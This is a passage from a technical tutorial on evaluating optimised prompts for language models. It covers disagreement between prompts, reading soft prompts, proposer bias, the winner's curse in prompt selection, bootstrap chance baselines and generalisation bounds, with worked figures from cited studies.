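|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The row with 32 disagreements is what we would expect if the two prompts' errors were unrelated, because they would then share 4 errors (20% of 20). Real prompts usually disagree less, since some messages are hard for the model under any prompt. With more than two labels, two wrong answers can also differ, so the experimenter should compare the answers themselves and not just whether they are right.

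The engineer's best and worst prompts scored 82 and 74. Their outputs must differ on at least 8 messages and could differ on as many as 44. She can replace the earlier guess of 20 by counting the differences for each of the ten pairs among her five prompts.

Disagreement among several prompts can be summarised as the average disagreement over all pairs, or as the share of items on which at least two prompts give different answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call the second measure ambiguity. If four of the engineer's prompts label a message a complaint and one doesn't, that message counts fully towards ambiguity, but only four of the ten pairs disagree on it. Ambiguity never falls as prompts are added, so it isn't comparable between a study with three runs and one with ten.

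Ganesh and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can stay almost the same across prompts while many of its answers change. They gave language models multiple-choice medical questions and shuffled the order of the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy (34.6%) and changed its answer on 31.0%. These were simple variants of one prompt, and a model that is right only a third of the time is probably guessing often. Optimised prompts on an easier task should disagree less. In the same study, most of the larger models changed their answers on only around 20% of the questions in a benchmark of common misconceptions.

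Some outputs would differ between runs even if nobody changed the prompt. Han and Kim therefore ran their starting prompt twice and compared the outputs. At most 0.7% of items went from meeting a requirement to breaking it, so they could treat anything well above that as an effect of the new prompt. The engineer should likewise run each prompt twice, measure how often its outputs differ, and subtract that rate, at least roughly, from the rate of disagreement between prompts.

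A comparison of prompts under one output limit also may not hold under another. In Han and Kim's main experiment, the model could write at most 200 tokens per answer. The optimised prompts led it to reason at length first, and on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, 14% to 47% of its replies, depending on the optimiser, ended before giving an answer. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every reply contained an answer, and MIPROv2's prompts went from the worst of the three optimisers' (40.6% correct) to the best (63.9%).

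### Why different prompts get similar scores

A prompt can get 20 of 100 messages wrong in about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways, all of which give a score of 80, so prompts can have the same score but behave differently. *p1* found that large, varied test sets bring scores even closer together. Several experiments suggest that there are also many good prompts.

*Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested random search for separators, the short text between an input and the model's answer, often "Answer:". The researchers drew 160 strings of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, scored each on 64 training examples, and kept the best one for the test set. Over nine classification tasks and eight models, these strings scored about 10% better, in relative terms, than the human-written separator, and within 1% of separators from optimisers that use a language model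 to write candidates. With GPT-2 Large, "Answer:" averaged 50.5%, the best random string 62.3%, and OPRO, one of those optimisers, 62.0%.

The human-written separator "Answer:" is a weak baseline, and picking the best of 160 random separators is already a search. But Lu, Wang and colleagues also found that a single random separator had, on average, a better than 40% chance of beating the human one. If so many strings work, there is little reason to expect five runs to return the same one. The result comes from classification with fairly small models, and random tokens should not be expected to replace a page of instructions on a harder task.

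Another line of evidence starts from a readable prompt and looks for gibberish that has the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this for 100 prompts with the model Vicuna 7B. For each prompt $p^*$, they sampled 100 outputs and then searched for a token string $p$ under which those outputs were as probable as possible. They measured how closely $p$ reproduces $p^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

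$$D(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(o\mid p^*)-\log P(o\mid p)\big]$$

Here $o$ is an output sampled under the original prompt. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same 100 outputs and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them.

One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. The garbled string is closer, but with natural logarithms, a typical output is still about 80 times less probable under it than under the original. Across the 100 prompts, the garbled strings came closer than GPT-4's suggestions 92% of the time when the search started from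 those suggestions, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. A readable prompt and an unreadable one can therefore come equally close to the same behaviour, and comparing their texts would then be misleading.

Different texts have the same effect in these experiments, but in *ADAPT* (2026), searches that start from the same text do not end equally well. The paper looks for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. One of its methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps one token at a time. When GCG was run repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically spanned 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. The paper infers that the runs get stuck at different local optima, which are strings that no single swap improves. Two runs that end with different strings may therefore have found equally good solutions or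 unequal ones.

Long prompts can also score similarly because they share the one ingredient that raises the score, even if they differ in nearly everything else. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the best prompt that GEPA found for mathematics problems worked largely by specifying a final-answer format that the scoring program would accept. The study compared answers to 250 problems before and after optimisation and found no case where the new prompt had corrected demonstrably wrong mathematics. Any prompt with that formatting rule would probably have raised the score about as much, whatever else it contained.

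### Trying to read soft prompts

The instructions in soft prompts are much harder to compare because there is no text to code. Lester and colleagues instead looked up the real token nearest to each vector and got mostly unreadable results. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can't be trusted even when the result is readable.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, on five classification tasks. Each soft prompt had to do well on its task and also stay near an unrelated text $t$. The training therefore minimised

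$$\text{task loss}(p)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2$$

where $E(t)$ is the table of vectors for the text and $\gamma$, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the text pulls. There were 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. Khashabi and colleagues trained with three seeds for each.

On four of the tasks, the nearest words matched the unrelated text with an average F1 of 94 to 98%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.0% relative to soft prompts trained without the pull. On the remaining task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the F1 was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One soft prompt for rating film reviews worked as well as those trained without the pull, though its nearest words were a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether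 the text was unrelated to the task or a true description of it.

Part of the explanation is that each token has a whole region of points nearer to it than to any other token, so infinitely many soft prompts translate to the same words. The model's layers can respond very differently to points within one region. Khashabi and colleagues pulled their soft prompts towards misleading text and also began each search there, so they did not show that ordinary runs end up near such text. Even so, comparing the nearest words of two soft prompts doesn't show whether the prompts do the same thing.

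One way to check the words nearest to a soft prompt is to paste them into the prompt directly. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that this loses all of the soft prompt's gain. They also rewarded a search over ordinary tokens for finding more likely text. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 81% to 71%, and the sample prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is little easier to understand.

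Later methods use a language model to interpret soft prompts. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) presents one called InSPEcT. It runs the model on the soft prompt, then copies the resulting internal activations into a second pass, in which the model writes the next entry in a list of task descriptions. For a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews, the model wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate and longer. They were often unclear early in training, and Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the results because both accuracy and readability were poor.

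Ramati and colleagues trained three soft prompts from different random values for each task and prompt length, but they averaged the results instead of comparing the three. Their most useful experiment for an auditor used ten soft prompts, also trained from different random values, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task contain known shortcuts, such as words that happen to go with one answer. When a prompt's description mentioned such a word, the model's predictions tended to favour the associated answer; otherwise, they were unbiased on average.

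*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) tested InSPEcT on new tasks, where it did much worse. The method requires choosing which layer to copy from and which to copy to, and most of the 1,024 possible combinations in Llama 3.1 8B produced nonsense. Even with the best pair found, InSPEcT described a soft prompt for sorting sentences about musical instruments as being about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe.

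Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using 539 tasks for which they had both a soft prompt and a written instruction. Used as ordinary prompts on unseen tasks, the translations reached about 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. The original written instructions did not score much higher than the translations, so translation errors explain only part of the gap. Some translations failed completely. One turned a soft prompt for rating film reviews into an instruction to sort messages into invitations, retweets and information.

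The translator has a more basic limitation for comparing runs. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained it on descriptions of tasks, so it can describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. Two soft prompts trained on the same task could rely on entirely different clues and still get the same translation.

*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) describes a way to read a soft prompt by asking the model what instruction it was just given. The model can't answer with an ordinary soft prompt, but it can if the soft prompt was trained inside a sentence such as "Please §.", where § marks its position. In one case it correctly reported an instruction to respond in Spanish. This makes new soft prompts easier to read but doesn't help with existing ones. The model can also give many descriptions of a single soft prompt. For a more complex literary style, these included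 instructions to imitate William S. Burroughs and J. G. Ballard. Different descriptions from two runs would therefore not prove that the soft prompts differ. With the methods available in 2026, comparing answers item by item is the most dependable way to compare soft prompts.

### Agreement that comes from the proposer

When five runs produce similar instructions, their agreement is usually weaker evidence than agreement among independent runs, because they usually share a starting prompt and a proposer model. The proposer may also generate only a few distinct kinds of instruction.

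In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how little variety a model can produce when it repeatedly changes a program. The experiment used programs, not prompts, so it bears on prompts only by analogy. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked the model to change it, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so no score influenced which programs came next. They ran 30 independent chains for each of four instructions, all starting from the same program, and counted the distinct programs and structural templates in each chain. A template keeps a program's branches and loops but leaves out details such as left or right.

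| Instruction to the model | Distinct programs per chain | Distinct templates per chain |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |

Under the first instruction, most chains spent all 300 steps changing details within a single template. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program visited about 143 templates, so the small programming language did not cause this lack of variety. Some of the contrast is unsurprising, because a request for small changes should produce small changes. But in a wider test of 50 instructions, similar-sounding ones often led to very different amounts of variety, and 87% of chains visited fewer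 than 20 templates.

The number of templates also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed within a single template in its narrowest chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 in its widest. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the ranking of models is tentative.

A prompt search, by contrast, discards edits that score badly, which may push the proposer out of its habits. Gurkan and colleagues acknowledge that how selection interacts with these habits is an open question. Still, prompt optimisers can have the same problem. GEPA's fixed instructions ask the proposer for niche and domain-specific facts, so a list of such facts in every run is unsurprising. In Han and Kim's experiment, the prompts from all three optimisers led the model to reason before answering, but all three optimisers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer, so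 the agreement may partly reflect the proposer's habits. Reasoning may well have helped, since scores rose a great deal, but Han and Kim did not test its effect separately.

Runs can also produce identical prompts because none of them changed the starting prompt. In one experiment in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA returned its one-line starting prompt unchanged. If five runs did this, their prompts would match exactly, but that would show only that the search had found no acceptable improvement.

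One practical check is to repeat some runs with a proposer from another developer. Another, which borrows from Gurkan and colleagues, is to have the proposer rewrite the starting prompt repeatedly, accepting every version, and count which phrases turn up. If "think step by step" appears in nine of ten of these chains of rewrites, finding it in every real run is only weak evidence that the task rewards it.

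### What a recurring phrase shows, and how to test it

Suppose that all five of the engineer's prompts tell the model to count sarcastic praise as a complaint. If that instruction is absent from the starting prompt and rare in rewrites made without selection, then selection probably makes it more common, at least on this data. But with only five runs, the true rate at which it appears could be as low as 48%, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval. The instruction may also suit a quirk of the messages, which were the same in all five runs.

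A phrase that appears in some runs but not others may be one of several ways to get the same gain. The runs without it may have a different rule that catches the same messages, which the item-by-item comparison would show. The phrase may also be harmless filler. A phrase found in only one run often comes from a training example that the proposer happened to see, as the Madeira advice in Agrawal and colleagues' prompt presumably did. A rare phrase can still be the reason one run did better than the rest, and one appearance in five runs is compatible with the phrase appearing in anywhere from 0.5% to 72% of runs in the long term.

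The engineer can test whether a phrase matters by deleting it from one prompt, leaving everything else unchanged, and running both versions on the same newly labelled messages. Counting how often the phrase appears across runs cannot settle this. Suppose that out of 200 messages, 14 go from right to wrong when she deletes the phrase and 4 go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. If the phrase did nothing, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. That is fair evidence that the phrase matters if she chose it in advance and tested only that one. If she tests ten phrases that all do nothing, there is a better than one in four chance that at least one will look this important.

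If deleting a phrase changes nothing, that isn't conclusive either. The prompt may contain the same advice twice, in which case an effect may appear only when both versions are deleted. Rules can also depend on each other. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* describes a prompt that made results worse. One of its rules looked responsible, but similar instructions occurred elsewhere in the prompt, so the study attributed the harm to the prompt as a whole. Deletion tests only whether this prompt needs the phrase, so it is also useful to add the phrase to a prompt that lacks it and see whether it helps there.

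The most thorough deletion tests are on unreadable strings. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) collected 208 ten-token strings that each make the model Pythia 6.9B write a particular continuation. They deleted one token at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. The last token could almost never be removed.

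They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Of the tokens, 76.4% had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, and half of all tokens had 15 or fewer. Some tokens had many unrelated substitutes even though deleting them changed the output, so the output apparently depended on there being a token in that position but little on which one.

Melamed and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. Replacing tokens with a marker for unknown text hurt the garbled prompts more than the readable ones, which suggested that nearly every token mattered. But they tried only this one, unusual substitute. So if accuracy drops when the engineer deletes a phrase, that does not prove that the phrase's content was responsible. She should also replace the phrase with an unrelated sentence of similar length. If accuracy recovers, the model was responding to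 the prompt's length or layout rather than to her rule about sarcasm.

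## Why the best-scoring prompt looks better than it is

The engineer's best prompt labelled 82 of the 100 validation messages correctly, but she should expect lower accuracy on new messages. Every score is partly luck, and a prompt that happens to suit these 100 messages is more likely to come first. The winning prompt has therefore usually been lucky, and its luck won't carry over to new messages. The average amount by which the winning prompt's score exceeds its true accuracy is called the selection bias, or winner's curse.

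### Twenty equally good prompts

Write the measured score of prompt $i$ as its true accuracy plus an error:

$$\hat F_i = F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

In the simplest case, $N$ prompts all have the same true accuracy $F$, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best score is then $F$ plus the largest of $N$ errors, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat F_i\big] = F + s\,m_N$$

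where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and the validation set has 100 messages. Then $s=\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points, and $m_{20}$ is 1.87. The best of the 20 will score about 78.6% on average, 8.6 points above its true accuracy. With 1,000 messages, the excess is 2.7 points.

| Prompts compared | $m_N$ | Excess with 100 items (points) | Excess with 1,000 items (points) |
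|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.9 | 4.7 |

The first few prompts cause most of the inflation in the best score. Some papers replace $m_N$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is close only when $N$ is very large. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four prompts.

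In a real search the errors aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same messages. If any two errors have correlation $r$, each error has a shared part with variance $rs^2$ and a part of its own with variance $(1-r)s^2$. The shared part raises or lowers all scores equally, so it can't affect which prompt wins. The expected excess is therefore

$$s\sqrt{1-r}\;m_N$$

With $r=0.5$, the 8.6 points in the example become 6.1.

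The engineer can count disagreements between prompts instead of estimating $r$. If two equally good prompts give different results on a share $q$ of $n$ messages, each prompt's own error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q/2n}$. She assumes they differ on 20 of 100 messages, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The best of five equally good prompts would then lead their average by about 3.7 points. Her best prompt leads the average of 78 by 4 points.

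Even the 78 is probably too high, because each run picked its prompt by its score on those same 100 messages. The starting prompt's score of 70 doesn't have this selection bias, because nobody picked that prompt for its score. Part of the apparent gain from 70 to 78 therefore also comes from selection bias.

### When some prompts really are better

Now suppose the true accuracies differ, with standard deviation $t$ around their average. The scores then have variance $t^2+s^2$, and the winner leads the average score by $m_N\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. Only part of that lead comes from quality. If both quality and error follow bell curves, the share that is real, on average, is

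$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}$$

With $t=2$ points, $s=4.6$ points and 20 prompts, the winner appears to be 9.3 points better than the average prompt. Only 16% of that lead is real, or about 1.5 points. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, since it gains those 1.5 points. Increasing the validation data to 1,000 messages lowers the apparent lead to 4.6 points but raises the real one to 3.0, because more data helps to select a better prompt.

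(When errors are correlated, the standard deviation of each prompt's own error replaces $s$.) The engineer's five scores have a variance of 8.5, and chance alone should produce about 10. Her best estimate of $t$ is therefore zero, but five scores are too few to rule out real differences of a few points.

Hu and Tang derive the same share and test it on searches in which Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites. Hu and Tang also scored each rewrite on 600 held-out items, using some of the items to pick a winner and the rest to measure its true quality. When they picked on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the setting. The formula's predicted share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because it assumes a bell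 curve.

Many optimisers keep any edit that scores higher than the prompt it replaces, which makes the bias worse if most edits are harmful. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the prompt they replaced. Suppose an edit lowers true accuracy by 4.6 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4.6 points. The edit will still score higher about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise accuracy by 2.4 points on average.

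A search repeats this test many times on the same items. In a preregistered study with eight runs per setting, Hu and Tang found that the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item searches showed a gain of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below the starting prompt's.

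They also ran GEPA and MIPROv2, with five seeds each. These are the gains over the starting prompt with 16 validation items:

| Optimiser | Task | Gain on validation items (points) | Gain on held-out items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Sorting questions by type of answer (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Sorting bank queries (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |
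| MIPROv2 | Sorting bank queries (Banking77) | 5 | −1.6 |

With 256 validation items and the same budget, GEPA's two gains differed by at most 3 points. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains for GEPA on separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on them.

A larger validation set did not give GEPA better prompts, though. Scoring each candidate uses more of the budget, so GEPA tries fewer of them. With a larger budget, the runs with 16 items collected 91 candidates and the runs with 256 items only 9, and their held-out gains on TREC were similar. MIPROv2 draws up its list of instructions in advance, so it doesn't lose candidates this way. The larger set raised MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

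Some optimisers guarantee that the leading candidate's validation score never falls. Acharya and colleagues prove this for SPLICE, which keeps the first score it computes for each candidate. But it also keeps scores that are high by luck, so the guarantee covers the score and not the prompt's quality. They acknowledge that the leading candidate's score is biased upward because it is the maximum over the whole search.

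The loss is sometimes smaller. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The optimiser also read the validation examples, so the lost third reflects both selection bias and direct fitting to those examples.

### How large the real differences are

*p1* measures how the real differences between prompts compare with the luck in the model's answers. It had a model write 16 prompts and collected 128 answers to each question under each prompt. In slightly simplified notation, if a prompt's score comes from $K$ questions with $M$ answers each, the variance of the scores is about

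$$t_K^2+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{KM}$$

where $t_K$ is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies on those $K$ questions, $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, and the bar means an average. The first term is the signal that a search can follow, and the second is noise.

On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about format and wording, the signal was larger than the noise, and a prompt search trained on 64 instruction-following tasks raised Qwen3-4B's score from 35.0% to 39.5%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the noise was larger, and a search trained on all 30 problems from 2024 made almost no difference on the 2025 problems.

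Adding varied questions can shrink the signal because $t_K^2$ is roughly $V_a+V_c/K$, in the notation of the earlier variance formulas. Lasting differences between prompts ($V_a$) remain, while differences due to which questions happen to suit which prompt ($V_c/K$) average out. More answers per question would reduce the noise, but a search with a fixed total number of answers must collect fewer per question as it adds questions.

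*p1* reports that the ratio of signal to noise fell on AIME as the number of questions, $K$, grew, but stayed constant on IFBench when the number of answers per question was fixed. It concludes that the same prompts do better on most of IFBench's questions. That seems a little too strong, because the ratio would also be constant if a prompt's performance on one question were unrelated to its performance on the others. Signal and noise would then both fall in proportion to $1/K$. If the same prompts did better on every question, the ratio would rise.

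The method that gives the paper its name trains on the few questions where the prompts differ most. This strengthens the signal, but much of the added signal is $V_c/K$, which is real for those questions and worthless for others. The results on IFBench illustrate the danger:

| Training tasks | Rise in training reward (0 to 1) | IFBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | – | 35.0 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 39.5 |
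| 16 | 0.18 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35.7 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 35.4 |

The fewer tasks the search used, the more its own score rose and the less the prompt helped on new tasks.

The method worked better on AIME, where the full set had given the search no useful signal. Training on one pair of problems raised accuracy on the 2025 problems from 47.0% to 54.0%, and training on another pair raised it to 50.1%. Training on single problems gave 47.8% and 45.0%. The 54.0% is the best of five subsets compared on test problems, so it also has some selection bias. Still, both pairs improved on the unoptimised model in all four mathematics tests, which is less likely to happen by chance. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were much smaller and accuracy fell on one of the four tests.

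### How much chance alone would give

A gain over the starting prompt can be compared with the chance baseline, which is the gain that the best of $N$ prompts would show on average if none were truly better. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimate it from the model's recorded answers, without assuming a bell curve or a value for $r$. Their method is a paired bootstrap:

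1. Score the starting prompt and all $N$ others on the same test examples, and record each prompt's gain.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from these examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every prompt.
3. Recompute each prompt's gain on the new set and subtract the gain recorded in step 1. What remains is the effect of the draw alone, as if the prompt were no better than the starting prompt.
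4. Record the largest of the $N$ results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 4,000 draws in total.

The average of the 4,000 maxima is the chance baseline. The share of maxima that equal or exceed the observed best gain is a p-value for the best-scoring prompt. Using the same draw for all prompts preserves the correlation between their errors.

Marchenko and Somov applied it to three benchmarks. CivilComments tests whether a model can tell if a comment is toxic, MultiNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence contradicts another, and the third tests toxicity detection in six languages. On each benchmark, between 9 and 25 prompts came from optimisers such as GEPA, and the other 11 were one-line edits of the starting prompt that made the model stricter or more lenient. Each prompt's score was its accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst, with both answers weighted equally. Examples were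 grouped by the identities mentioned in CivilComments, by genre in MultiNLI, and by language in the third benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain (points) | Chance baseline (points) | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

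The best of 36 prompts on CivilComments gained 1.9 points, which is less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. A reader told only about the 1.9-point gain couldn't know this. The result doesn't prove that all 36 prompts were useless, since a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed when chance alone can produce a gain of 5.0. The gain on MultiNLI is hard to explain by selection, but it may still depend on the model. None of the gains that Marchenko and Somov tested on other models held up.

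The baseline has to come from the prompts that could be selected as the best. Before one of their searches, Marchenko and Somov used the one-line edits to estimate the 5% threshold at 3.1 points, but the optimised prompts later gave 4.4. The optimised prompts changed about twice as many answers as the edits did, so their scores could vary more by chance. $N$ must also include every prompt that could have been selected for its score on those examples, including those that the experimenter discarded.

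*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* applies a simpler version to validation gains. It takes the selected prompt's gain or loss on each validation question, shifts these so that they average zero, and flips their signs at random to imitate a useless prompt. It then records the best of $k$ such imitations, where $k$ is the number of candidates the search had scored, and repeats this 20,000 times. The study ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a page of instructions placed in front of the prompt. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points of the score that each search used, were:

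| Search | Candidates | Validation gain | Typical gain by chance (median) | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Wikipedia questions | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, Wikipedia questions | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

A validation gain of 6.0 points was no evidence of real improvement after a search of 20 candidates on 50 questions, but it was considerable evidence after a search of three candidates on 100. Four searches are too few to establish the method as a test, and a later run gives another reason not to treat it as one. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on validation data for the Wikipedia questions but lost 3.2 on test data. The study has no saved chance distribution for that run, but such a large reversal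 suggests that something besides ordinary selection noise contributed.

Selection bias can also make an optimiser look worse than it is. Marchenko and Somov checked whether 12 runs on the toxicity task had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. On average, the best candidate in each run, counting the returned prompt itself, scored 2.1 points above the returned prompt. Taking the maximum of several noisy scores inflates the result, so they then picked the best candidate on one half of the test examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half. The difference fell to −0.1 points, with an uncertainty of about one point, so there was no sign that the optimisers had discarded better prompts.

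### The worst group adds a second selection

The experimenter scores each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group, then picks the prompt with the best score. Both the worst group and the best prompt are chosen from noisy numbers. Marchenko and Somov measured the effect of choosing the worst group by recomputing the chance baseline with accuracy over the whole test set. The baseline fell from 2.7 to 0.8 points on CivilComments, from 1.4 to 0.4 on MultiNLI and from 1.9 to 0.6 on the toxicity task. Using the worst group therefore makes the baseline about three times as high.

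One reason is that each group contains only a fraction of the test examples, so its accuracy is noisier. To isolate this effect, Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups without changing any of the model's answers. On the undivided test set, 17 of 22 optimised prompts showed a significant gain, but with ten random groups, typically none did.

The other reason is that the worst group can change between bootstrap draws. On CivilComments, a typical prompt kept the same worst group in only 47% of draws, compared with 91% on MultiNLI. Two prompts may then be scored on different groups, which makes their errors less correlated and lets the best of $N$ score higher by chance. For equal numbers of prompts, the chance baseline on CivilComments was about twice that on MultiNLI, although the error bars for individual prompts were only about a quarter wider.

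The same choice can hide a real improvement. One GEPA prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the reported gain was only 2.4 points and was not significant. Reporting the gain for the group that was worst under the starting prompt avoids this problem, because that group stays the same whichever prompt is selected.

### The argument that overfitting is limited

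A search that can try millions of prompts often doesn't overfit its training data as badly as one might expect. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains why by counting prompts.

For a single prompt that nobody chose by its score, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of independent examples. For $N$ prompts, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $N$ times as large. This step is the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $N$ prompts at once,

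$$\text{true error}\le\text{measured error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The allowance grows slowly with the number of prompts, $N$, because it depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 17 points for 20 prompts and 25 points for 20,000.

This agrees with the earlier selection-bias formula, where $m_N$ also grows very slowly. Trying more prompts adds little to the bias, but the first 20 can already add 8.6 points when each is scored on 100 examples. Using more examples helps in both cases.

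The bound holds for a list of prompts written in advance. If the search instead writes new candidates in response to earlier scores, $N$ must include every prompt it might have produced. For strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln N$ is 216. The allowance is then 105 points with 100 examples, which is useless, and 10 points with 10,000.

A better bound takes into account that some prompts are more plausible than others. Before seeing the data, the experimenter gives every possible prompt $p$ a prior probability $P(p)$, for instance the probability that a language model would write it. The allowance becomes

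$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+2}{2n-1}}$$

so natural-sounding prompts need a smaller allowance than gibberish. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, PAC being short for "probably approximately correct". Akinwande and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. Some prompts were handwritten, and others came from a search that added one token at a time to raise training accuracy. The figures are error rates in per cent:

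| Data and prompts | Training error | Test error | Union bound | Bound with a language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, searched with 20 images per class | 2.0 | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |

The bounds in the first three rows are impressive for this field, where bounds above 100% are common. The last row is closer to what someone optimising prompts with a few hundred examples would face. The bound there is loose, and the test error is almost seven times the training error, which shows overfitting.

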